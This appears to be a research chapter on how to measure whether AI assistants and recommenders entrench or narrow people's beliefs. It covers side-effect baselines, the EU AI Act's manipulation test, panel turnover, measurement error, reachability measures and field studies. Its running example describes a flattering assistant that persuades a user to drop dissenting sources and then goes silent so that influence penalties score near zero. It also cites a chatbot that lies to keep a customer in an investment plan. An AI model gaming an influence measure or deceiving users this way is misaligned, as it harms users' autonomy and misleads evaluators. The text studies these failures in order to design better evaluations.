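| Comparison | Where it leaves the person | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | Agreeing (0) | Tutoring (0.70) |
| Older, less agreeable chatbot | 0.75 | Agreeing (0.05) | Tutoring (0.65) |
| Silence | 0.585 | Silent (0) | Tutoring (0.485) |
| Even-handed default policy | 0.52 | Silent (0.065) | Tutoring (0.42) |
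| Ideal user | 0.10 | Tutoring (0) | Flattering (0.80) |

The agreeing assistant beats the silent one whenever the comparison leaves the person above about 0.69, halfway between 0.585 and 0.80. An evaluator who can't determine the natural course exactly may still be able to tell whether it ends above or below 0.69.

### Restarting the comparison at every step

An evaluator also has to decide when the comparison begins. The inaction baseline starts on the person's first day using the system. The stepwise inaction baseline starts with the person as they are this week and estimates how they would change if the system were silent for one week. This requires only a short forecast, which an operator can test by withholding occasional replies at random. It also removes the incentive for offsetting, because the system is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change.

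For the agreeing assistant, each weekly deviation is 0.03, the amount the person's credence would have fallen in a week of silence. The twelve deviations sum to 0.36, which is more than 0.215 because each weekly comparison restarts from 0.80, where the evidence lowers credence fastest.

Now suppose that, on the assistant's advice, the person has cancelled a newspaper and muted some friends who disagree with them, so the evidence closes only 2 per cent of the gap each week instead of 10. If the assistant had stayed silent for a week, the person's belief would have moved by just 0.006, and the twelve deviations therefore sum to 0.072. The assistant now has a stronger hold on the belief, but its score has fallen by four-fifths. If the comparison starts from the first day, when the person still read the newspaper and heard from those friends, the score stays at 0.215.

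The assistant could even stop talking once the sources are gone. Its silence would score 0 every week, because the evaluator's baseline is also silence. After twelve weeks the person would still be at 0.735, compared with 0.585 if they had kept their old sources, and about 70 per cent of the entrenchment would remain.

Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the same fault with objects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, so there is nothing to penalize. By the time it falls off and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Their fix, the *inaction rollout*, compares two projected futures in which the agent does nothing more, one following its latest action and one without that action.

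For beliefs, the fork comes when the assistant gets the person to drop their sources. Let $b_k^{\text{cut}}$ be their credence $k$ weeks later without those sources, and $b_k^{\text{kept}}$ their credence with them. Adapting the formula that Krakovna and colleagues use gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \,\big|\,b_k^{\text{cut}} - b_k^{\text{kept}}\,\big|$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later weeks less weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the pruning costs the assistant 0.114 at the moment it happens. A simpler method compares the two futures in a single week, but the answer then depends on the week: the gap is 0.024 after one week, 0.151 after twelve, and at its widest, about 0.164, around week twenty.

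Rollouts have two drawbacks. They require a forecast of the person's beliefs over many weeks, which the stepwise baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. They also give the agent no credit for reversing what it did. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which could let the wind knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. Similarly, an assistant that later encouraged the person to take the newspaper again would not cancel its earlier penalty. Under the formula above, it would incur a second one, because the absolute difference penalizes a change in either direction.

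### When the system cannot do nothing

All these calculations assume that the system can stay silent and that its silence doesn't influence the person. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction can be disastrous when a system is in continuous control. For example, a car on a highway will probably crash if the AI driving it does nothing. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, since the AI may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. They call designing safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

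An assistant that someone consults every day raises a similar difficulty. If the person asks each morning whether the claim is true, every response has some effect, even a refusal or an error message. A refusal may suggest that the claim is too explosive to discuss. An error message may send the person to another chatbot, and if that one agrees with them, "silence" leaves them at 0.80. The agreeing assistant's score then drops from 0.215 to 0, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

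Switching the assistant off for a month wouldn't show what the person would think if they had never had it. Someone who has relied on it for two years may have lost touch with the friends they used to argue with, or got out of the habit of looking things up. The trial would show what happens when someone the assistant has already changed stops using it, and they may stay at 0.80 because they no longer come across anything else that might change their mind.

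Carroll and colleagues faced this problem in an example from their 2024 paper, in which a recommender can show either ordinary news or clickbait. The recommender has no null action, so they treated showing the news as the default because they expected a recommender based on upvotes to do that. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, but they still think the do-nothing policy is useful for analysing what systems have an incentive to do. They say designers should be even more cautious about a system's influence when that policy is especially hard to define.

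An evaluator can at least replace "nothing" with something specific, such as the same neutral summary for every user, and report the results under more than one defensible comparison. In the running example, if every comparison leaves the person below 0.69, the agreeing assistant has more influence than the silent one, whichever comparison is right. If some leave the person above 0.69 and others below, the evaluation can't show which assistant has more influence.

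### The counterfactual test in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of this comparison, in a ban on certain manipulative systems that has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" as a result, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended Article 5, but its recitals attribute the change to the spread of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate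 images and child sexual abuse material.

"Otherwise" makes this a counterfactual test. The law compares the person's decision with the one they would have made, not with what they intended beforehand. "Otherwise" most naturally means "without the technique", which is narrower than "without the system". The comparison would then be with the same product without the manipulation, which is closer to a trusted default policy than to silence.

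The wording does not require the decision to change what the person is doing. For example, a customer is about to leave an expensive investment plan when a chatbot falsely tells her that leaving would trigger a large tax bill, so she decides to stay. She would not otherwise have taken that decision, so the test can cover it if the loss is significant. The test fits less well if the chatbot has reassured her so steadily that she never thinks of leaving. A court might treat each monthly payment as a decision to stay, or it might conclude that she took no decision.

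The test does not seem to cover beliefs that lead to no decision. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people may hold their original belief more or less strongly after an AI system's answer while their final decision stays the same. A regulator who looked only at decisions would miss those changes and any that the system had prevented.

The remaining conditions probably exclude most agreeable chatbots anyway. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines treat the conditions as cumulative, so a distorted decision isn't enough without a prohibited technique. Telling users that they are right is hardly subliminal, and it may be neither deceptive nor purposefully manipulative. The distortion must also go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on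 Prohibited AI Practices*. *Recital 29* adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the guidelines, it can be enough for the test that a system is, judged objectively, likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so. A regulator may therefore not have to prove what the customer with the investment plan would otherwise have done. If 30 per cent of customers left the plan after an accurate answer about tax and only 10 per cent after the false one, that would be strong evidence of distortion.

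## Choosing what to compare: average position, turnover, or freedom to change

An evaluator with a perfect baseline for natural change still has to decide what to compare with it. Comparing the group's average opinion, the obvious choice, can miss entrenchment completely.

Suppose a hundred people each give a claim a credence of 0.50. Without an assistant, half would have risen to 0.70 and half would have fallen to 0.30. Instead, they all use an assistant that tells them the question is too close to call, and they stay at 0.50. The average is 0.50 either way, so comparing averages gives the assistant an influence score of 0, even though it kept all hundred people from changing their minds.

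The same thing can happen with one person. Kanwal and Tran's measure is the distance between two expected states, so it averages over a person's possible futures before comparing them. If someone was equally likely to move up or down by 0.20, holding them still gives a distance of zero. Taking the distance for each possible future and then averaging would give 0.20, but that requires knowing where each person would have ended up, which a control group can't show.

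A control group shows the spread of opinion. In this example, the standard deviation would be 0.20 in the control group and 0 among the assistant's users, so comparing whole distributions is better than comparing averages, and it needs no extra data. But it works in this case only because everyone started with the same opinion.

### Turnover

Suppose a population divides evenly between two opinions, and 20 per cent of each side switches every year. The switches balance, so polls would show 50/50 every time, as they would if only 5 per cent switched. With a constant yearly chance $s$ of switching, people keep an opinion for an average of $1/s$ years, which is 5 years at 20 per cent and 20 years at 5 per cent. A system that cut switching from 20 to 5 per cent would prevent three-quarters of all changes of mind without changing the poll results.

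Good Authority's *More Americans than usual have been changing parties. Why?* explains that most repeated surveys question different people each time, so steady party shares could mean that nobody switches or that the switches cancel out. *Turnover*, the share of people whose position changes between two dates, distinguishes these cases. Measuring it takes a panel, a survey that returns to the same people.

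Opposite changes do cancel out on this scale. Pew Research Center's *Voters rarely switch parties, but recent shifts further educational, racial divergence* (2020) followed 11,077 registered American voters through five interviews between September 2018 and July 2020. Between the first interview and the last, 9 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners moved to the Democrats, 9 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners moved the other way, and the overall balance did not shift significantly. About one voter in five changed at least once during the study, so comparing only two interviews would have missed many people who left and came back.

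The natural rate of turnover also varies over time. In the panel that Good Authority describes, about 10 per cent of partisans switched to the other party between 2016 and 2020, and another 15 per cent became independents. That was markedly more switching than in an earlier panel covering 2008 to 2012. An evaluator therefore can't take a normal rate from an old survey and call anything below it entrenchment. The comparison needs a control group followed over the same months as the assistant's users.

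Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence covers this harm because it compares whole sequences of states. But one of the training objectives they analyse, "natural shifts", discards the information about how states follow one another. It rates each step using the states a person might naturally have been in at that date, weighted by their probabilities. For someone picked at random from the evenly divided population, each of the two states has a probability of one half every year, whether natural turnover is 20 per cent or 5 per cent.

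Measuring turnover between two answers can also miss changes in belief. The person in the running example would have gone from 0.80 to 0.585 without changing sides, so a yes-or-no question would record no change with or without the agreeing assistant. A panel that collects ratings from 0 to 100 can count anyone who moves by more than, say, 10 points. High turnover isn't good in itself, since a system that confused people into switching at random would also produce it.

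### How wrong answers hide the difference

Some people in a panel appear to switch only because one of their answers was wrong. Let $s$ be true turnover, and let $e$ be the chance that an answer is the opposite of what the person thinks. Someone who really switched will appear to have switched if both answers are right or both are wrong. Someone who didn't will appear to have switched if exactly one answer is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. If errors at the two dates are independent, observed turnover is

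$$s_{\text{obs}} = s\,[1 - 2e(1-e)] + (1-s)\,2e(1-e)$$

If 10 per cent of answers are wrong at each date, 18 per cent of people appear to switch even if nobody does. True turnover of 20 per cent then shows up as about 31 per cent, and true turnover of 5 per cent as about 21 per cent, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of about one and a half.

The study therefore needs many more people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between observed rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

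$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. This table works through several error rates:

| Wrong answers | Apparent switching if nobody switches | 20% turnover looks like | 5% turnover looks like | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 5% | about 75 |
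| 1.3% | 2.6% | 22% | 7% | about 95 |
| 7% | 13% | 28% | 17% | about 225 |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 21% | about 330 |
| 15% | 25% | 35% | 28% | about 600 |

These error rates are realistic. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) estimates such rates by asking people the same question twice. When three ordinary survey questions were repeated after about a week, between 86.7 and 97.4 per cent of people gave the same answer, which implies error rates of roughly 7 to 1.3 per cent. For "conjoint" questions, in which people choose between two options, such as political candidates, that differ in several ways at once, agreement was only about 77 per cent, even though the questions were repeated moments later.

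Better wording may not help much. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found that, on average, 23 per cent of people gave a different answer when asked an identical two-way question again, across 53 surveys that mostly used the conjoint format. Jenke and King also tested improved versions of four questions from an American election survey, and none reduced the inconsistency significantly. They attribute much of it to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. Always picking A was the best strategy, yet 45 per cent mixed their votes.

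This randomness creates a trap for anyone measuring entrenchment. If a person gives one answer with probability $p$ each time, two answers will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. An assistant that makes people surer of themselves, raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95, cuts apparent turnover from 32 per cent to 9.5 per cent. It need not have prevented any change of mind. An evaluator can check for this by asking the question twice in one sitting, with other questions in between, in both groups. If $m$ is the share of a group whose same-day answers differ, then true turnover is approximately

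$$s = \frac{s_{\text{obs}} - m}{1 - 2m}$$

The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't bring the sample size back down.

People also drop out of panels, and Jenke and King warn that if those who stay are more consistent than those who leave, a survey will underestimate how often answers change. Such a difference seems likely in surveys about politics. Pew Research Center found that 61 to 63 per cent of consistent partisans followed public affairs most of the time, compared with 36 to 41 per cent of those who had changed party, and people with little interest in a subject are presumably quicker to drop out of a survey about it. If the control group lost more of its switchers than the assistant group did, the comparison could miss real entrenchment.

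Differences in turnover are even harder to detect in short studies. At a steady rate of change, yearly turnover of 20 per cent is only 6 per cent over three months, and 5 per cent is only 1.3 per cent. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, a study would need about 2,800 people per group to tell these rates apart.

### Freedom to change

Someone who has held an opinion for ten years may be unable to change it, or may be able to but have never had a reason to. Turnover is zero in both cases, so to tell them apart an evaluator needs to measure which changes are still possible.

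Relative reachability, one of the deviation measures from the sushi experiment, is such a measure. It averages how much reachability each possible state has lost compared with the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. In the discounted version of their experiments, $\gamma_r$ was 0.99, so each extra step costs about 1 per cent. The maximum runs over everything the *agent* could do. That is sensible for a robot, where the question is whether it can still put things back.

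For beliefs, the measure counts the assistant's ability to change the user's mind instead of the user's own. Suppose an assistant could talk any user into any opinion within five messages. Every opinion then has a reachability of at least $0.99^5$, or 0.95, however firmly the user would hold the present one if left alone. A more persuasive assistant would get an even smaller penalty. Without the discount, the measure is more lenient still, because it penalizes only irreversible changes, and people can nearly always be argued out of an opinion eventually.

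One way to repair it is to count only what the person can reach alone. The following version is an illustration, not an established measure:

$$R_{\text{alone}}(x; y) = \mathbb{E}\big[0.99^{\,N_{\text{alone}}(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_{\text{alone}}$ is the number of exposures to opposing arguments that the person needs before changing from $x$ to $y$, with the assistant silent. Reachability is 0.90 if ten exposures are enough, and 0.61 if months of agreement have raised the number to fifty. It falls before the person has met any of those arguments, so this measure could detect entrenchment earlier than a panel could. Someone who would never change contributes 0, so a group scores 0.45 if half its members need ten exposures and the other half would never change.

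Reachability depends on whether each step is an exposure to an opposing argument or a week. Counting exposures measures how strongly the person resists opposing arguments, but not how rarely they meet them. If they still need only ten exposures, but get one a month instead of one a week, the count stays the same while the wait grows from 10 weeks to about 43. With weeks as steps, reachability falls from 0.90 to 0.65.

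A researcher can't observe $N_{\text{alone}}$ directly but could estimate it by giving former users and a control group the same series of opposing articles and counting how many each person reads before changing sides. The result would depend on the articles, and the test itself would change some minds.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) similarly criticizes several earlier side-effect penalties for considering only the agent's own future abilities. It instead rewards an agent partly for how well others will be able to do afterwards, given a set of guesses about what they want. One variant penalizes losses without crediting improvements, but it measures those losses from the initial state, which for beliefs would bring back the static baseline.

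*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a helper trained to increase another agent's *choice* without guessing what that agent wants. In its simplest form, choice is the number of states the agent can reach within $n$ steps by behaving as it normally does. A second form uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, so that states the agent would hardly ever reach count for little. Both forms take the helper's actions as given. Otherwise, an assistant that argued for a different side every day could get credit for the variety this caused in its user's opinions.

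The entropy form distinguishes the two switching rates in the evenly divided population, which the poll could not do. The entropy of a poll is 1 bit at either rate, but the entropy of one person's opinion next year, given their opinion now, is 0.72 bits when 20 per cent switch and 0.29 bits when 5 per cent do. However, this measure reaches its maximum of 1 bit when people decide whether to switch sides by tossing a coin, which few would call freedom.

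For recommenders, researchers have defined freedom by the content that users can get. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) counts an item as reachable if some permitted change to the user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) extends this to systems that choose partly at random. An item's reachability is then the highest probability of being recommended that the user could give it through permitted changes. Say a recommender shows its top choice 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random from a hundred other items. An item that the user can push to the top has a reachability of 0.9, while one they can't has a reachability of 0.001. The paper calls a user with few reachable items "pigeonholed".

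This measure uses the user's actions where relative reachability used the agent's, and it requires no theory of how people behave. But it describes the best case. A reader might be able to bring back the town council stories by rating thirty articles in exactly the right way, but never do it. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) also criticises the measure for covering a single round, and extends it to several rounds in which the system keeps responding to the user. None of these versions accounts for whether the reader would believe what they found.

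### Diversity of exposure

Narrowing calls for a measure of what people actually meet, and the simplest is a count of distinct topics or sources. Suppose the woman whose news app filled up with football still gets four topics, but football makes up 85 per cent of what she sees and the others 5 per cent each. The count is still four. Entropy also takes the proportions $p_i$ into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

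Four equally common topics give 2 bits, while her feed gives 0.85, about as much variety as 1.8 equally common topics.

Entropy can be high even when each person's feed is narrow, if the evaluator pools all users together. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a version that adds up recommendations across all users to measure how evenly a system spreads them over its catalogue. If four equal groups of users each saw a single topic, such as football or politics, and each group's topic was different, the pooled topic mix would be perfectly even, though each person's own entropy would be zero. "Coverage" is also ambiguous. *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that it usually means the share of items recommended across all users, but sometimes means the range of genres in a list. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen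 the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulate shopping recommenders and check separately whether each user's range shrinks, whether different users' lists grow more alike, and whether the whole system concentrates on fewer products.

Entropy also treats any two categories as equally different. The man who thinks renting is a waste of money might read ten articles from ten newspapers, all in favour of buying. His source count and source entropy would both be as high as ten articles allow. Distance measures address this by scoring how unlike the items are. *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) adds up the distances between every pair of items in a list and divides by the largest total possible for a list of that length, which gives a score from 0 to 1. It takes the distances from the recommender's own internal map of its content, however, and such a map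 may place articles for and against renting close together if the same house-hunters read both. *Bayesian-Guided Diversity in Sequential Sampling for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes Rao's quadratic entropy, which combines proportions with distances:

$$Q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

This is the average distance $d_{ij}$ between two items drawn at random. If distance means disagreement about renting, the ten articles score 0.

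Somebody therefore has to decide which differences count. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes "descriptive" diversity, meaning variety of any kind, from "normative" diversity, which serves a democratic aim such as including more voices and opinions. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for testing recommenders, includes measures of both kinds. One of its normative measures, calibration, compares recommendations with the reader's own preferences. If those preferences come from old reading habits, calibration has the same flaw as the static baseline, because a feed that never lets the preferences develop will look well calibrated.

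### Confidence

A belief can become harder to change while the person's rating of it stays the same. Suppose two people each rate a claim at 70 out of 100, but one bases this on 7 cases in favour and 3 against, and the other on 35 in favour and 15 against. Four more cases against would bring the first person to an even split, while the second would need twenty. A survey might detect this difference on the first day if it also included a question about how sure they were.

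But greater confidence doesn't prove entrenchment. The person with fifty cases has good reason to be surer, provided the cases are real and independent. The learners that Batista and Griffiths describe had no such reason, because the chatbot had chosen its examples to fit their guesses. Distinguishing justified confidence from entrenchment requires comparing each person's rise in confidence with the evidence they received.

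### Which harms each measure can detect

None of these quantities measures sycophancy, which concerns what the system says relative to the facts. An evaluator has to examine the replies themselves for that. The measures differ in how well they detect narrowing and entrenchment:

| Quantity | Narrowing | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | No | Only if the prevented changes would have gone mainly one way |
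| Spread of opinion at one date | No | Only if the prevented changes would have altered the spread |
| Turnover in a panel | No | Yes, given a control group and enough time |
| What the person can reach alone | Partly, if the steps are units of time | Yes, possibly early, but it is very hard to estimate |
| Items a user could get from a feed | Only limits that the user can't overcome | No |
| Source counts, entropy and distance | Yes, if they cover all of a person's sources | No |
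| Confidence | No | A warning sign only |

Measuring exposure and turnover together can also suggest a cause. If an assistant's users switch less often than the control group and also read fewer opposing sources, the missing sources may be the reason, and researchers could test this by restoring them. If the users switch less often but their reading is as varied as the control group's, the cause is more likely something in the conversations, such as the assistant having a ready answer to every opposing article they bring up.

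## Measuring suppressed change in feeds, search and recommendations

A system can only prevent changes of mind that people would otherwise have made, so the natural rate of change limits how much entrenchment an evaluator can find. That rate is low for most attitudes that surveys cover.

### How often adults change their minds

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey to separate lasting changes in people's answers from temporary ones. The survey interviewed panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years.

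They compared two models. Under "active updating", a person who changes their answer has a new starting point, so their latest answer is the best guide to the next one. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed tendency and departs from it only temporarily. An answer from four years ago then predicts today's as well as an answer from two years ago does. One equation covers both:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta\,y_1$$

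Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's answers at the three interviews, $\beta$ reflects how well the first two predict the third, and $\varphi$ is the weight on the more recent of the two. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 is evidence of settled dispositions, and a value nearer 1 is evidence of lasting change. Most estimates of $\varphi$ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the questions, the data gave no evidence of lasting change in anyone.

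One of the questions was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 gave a different answer at the second interview. If their answers had only fluctuated, with no lasting change, about 129 would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the 18 extra people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

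That is probably an undercount. Of the 257 people who changed their answer, 147 kept the new one. If some had changed for good and the rest were wavering, half of those wavering would also have kept the new answer by chance. That implies 37 lasting changers, since 37 plus half of the other 220 is 147. The 37 are 1.6 per cent of the sample, and chance could shift their number by about 30 either way. By Kiley and Vaisey's own count, most of the questions showed lasting change in less than 1 per cent of people and none in more than 5 per cent, and these figures would still be low if doubled.

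The same two researchers later used a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. A model of settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71 per cent of cases and a model of active updating did in 16 per cent. The rest were inconclusive.

The main reply came from Lersch, whose *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years. Lersch found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but it was small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change Lersch found at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They also analysed 609 questions from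 seven surveys in five countries, separating systematic variation in the answers into stable differences between people and changes within people. Change accounted for 9.4 per cent of that variation for the median question and no more than 26 per cent for any question. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe the change than about its size.

Studies must be very large to detect a drop in changes that are already rare. Suppose a system halved the two-year rate of lasting change on the abortion question, from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent. With three interviews and answers as noisy as those, a researcher would need about 26,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

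Lasting change is more common on some topics than others. All six questions about gay rights showed it, while prominent politicians were also changing their positions. On 22 questions the amount of change varied with age, and on most of those, people aged 30 or under changed more. Edelmann and colleagues found that change mattered more among people without a college degree on over 80 per cent of the American questions. An evaluator therefore has a better chance of detecting suppressed change by surveying young adults about something in the news than by surveying the whole population about gender roles.

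Kiley and Vaisey's method also leaves out any change that everyone makes together, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs it. An evaluator who estimated the natural rate of change from their figures could therefore underestimate how much change there was to prevent.

### Podcasts on Spotify

The largest of the field experiments concerns listening, where habits change faster. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based mainly on the music each person played. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

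The personalised shelf raised the number of podcasts played by 28.9 per cent. Among people who played at least one, the entropy of their listening across thirteen categories was 11.5 per cent lower than in the other group. Listeners also became less alike, and a measure of how far each person's mix of categories departed from the average rose by 6 per cent. Pooling all the listeners could therefore have hidden the narrowing in each person's listening, because the group's listening as a whole was more varied. Holtz and colleagues note that an earlier field experiment found the opposite pattern, and suggest that the studies differed because of their algorithms, settings and measures of diversity.

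Whether the personalised shelf narrowed people's listening depends on which users are included. The 11.5 per cent figure covers only people who played a podcast, and the personalised shelf led more people to do so. These extra listeners might have narrower tastes, so Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. Entropy fell in this group too. But across all users, entropy was 21.2 per cent higher with the personalised shelf, because people who play no podcasts score zero and the personalised shelf reduced their number.

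Nobody in the study listened to podcasts at the start, so both shelves widened people's listening relative to that starting point. Listening narrowed only in comparison with the popularity list. A group with no shelf would have been closer to an inaction baseline. Spotify had such a group, because it kept some users out of all home-screen experiments, but the analysis excluded them.

The personalised shelf may also have affected taste. In parts of the app where the shelf didn't appear, such as search, listeners in the personalised group had 3.3 per cent lower entropy, which suggests that they had begun to look for a narrower range of things themselves. After the trial, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalisation apparently had no lasting effect, but the data can't show what two years would do. Spotify gave everyone, including the comparison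 group, the personalised shelf in late May, less than a month after the trial ended.

### Like-minded posts on Facebook

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes as well as exposure. They worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to alter the feeds of consenting American users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. A classifier estimated each user's politics. The treatment group's feeds then gave a lower rank to everything from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side, whether or not it was political. The final sample was 23,377 people.

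Like-minded posts made up 36.2 per cent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the control group. Posts from the other side accounted for less than half of the difference, and posts from sources with no clear leaning accounted for the rest. The treatment group also reacted to a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they saw than the control group did.

Surveys after the election covered eight main outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and "affective polarization" (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). None of the eight changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. None of 272 subgroup results was significant either.

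When this trial is used as a test of entrenchment, the ordinary feed is the suspected cause, and the treatment removes part of it. If like-minded posts had been holding people's beliefs in place, the treated group should have started to change. But at the pace Lersch found, people would change by less than 0.002 standard deviations in three months. The smallest effect on affective polarization that the study could detect was 0.019, about ten times as large. Even if the ordinary feed had stopped all natural change and the treatment had restored it, the surveys would probably not have detected the change.

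Opinions may move faster around an election, and people who have heard little from the other side for years may have some opinions to revise once they hear more from it. The trial is good evidence against a large, quick effect of that kind, but much weaker evidence about a slow one.

The treatment was also milder than it sounds. It cut like-minded posts from about 143 a day to 92, but only about 7 per cent of the posts the median Facebook user saw were political. If the missing posts were about as political as the rest, each person lost three or four political posts a day from their own side. They could still get the same views from television, friends and other websites.

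### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

The YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues came closer to comparing narrow and broad content, because they tested mostly one-sided recommendations against balanced ones. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey, which is too short for many to change their minds about gun control on their own.

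The design could still have detected another kind of prevented change, in which balanced recommendations changed some people's minds while slanted ones left similar people's views unchanged. There was no detectable difference in attitudes, which is some evidence against this, at least for one sitting and two familiar political issues. A similar comparison using search engines gave a different result.

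### Search results that keep a belief in place

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 people. They argue that people tend to word searches to match what they already believe, and that a search engine designed for relevance then returns what they asked for. Someone who thinks coffee is bad for them types "caffeine health risks" and reads about the risks. This can happen without any data about the user, so turning off personalisation wouldn't solve the problem.

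In a first test of whether beliefs affect search terms, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way or the other, and the direction correlated weakly with the writer's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). Few people seem to do this on purpose. When another 713 people wrote searches about a food or drink of their choice, only 8 per cent said they were trying to confirm what they already believed.

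To test how the results affected beliefs, the researchers had 1,658 people search Google for a randomly assigned term, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, beliefs afterwards differed between groups in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a check on the caffeine study, 251 people saw identical results but believed they came from different searches. Their beliefs didn't differ, so the wording of the search alone hadn't caused the effect.

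The most direct test of suppressed change combined the two steps. 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine and wrote their own search term. About half then searched with that term, while the others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone then rated caffeine again. Leung and Urminsky used a slope to measure how strongly the first rating predicted the second. A slope of 1 would mean the initial differences between people remained in full, and a slope of 0 would mean they had disappeared.

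The slope was 0.64 for people who used their own search terms and 0.55 for those who used the broad one. On average, two people who started 2 points apart would end up about 1.3 points apart after their own searches and 1.1 points apart after the broad search. The evidence that the slopes differ is moderate (p = 0.029), and the size of the difference is uncertain. The paper's regression gives 0.14, while subtracting one slope from the other gives 0.09.

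A slope suits this question better than an average, in which opposite views can cancel out. Both slopes are well below 1, although noisy ratings would lower them even if nobody's belief had changed. The study shows that searching in their own words leaves people's beliefs more fixed than a broad search would, which is the "trusted default policy" here, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. But everyone in the study searched for something, so people who used their own words may still have changed their minds more than they would have without searching.

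Participants also gave their second rating straight after reading the results. Since most changes between survey interviews don't last, some of the extra updating from the broad search might have worn off within weeks. Short-lived beliefs can still matter. Among 346 Dutch students who chose an energy drink to take home after searching for information about caffeine, 52 per cent of those who had searched for its benefits took the caffeinated one, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks.

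Chatbots can have a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed each of 774 people ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of two opposite queries. The replies acknowledged the other side, but the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy.

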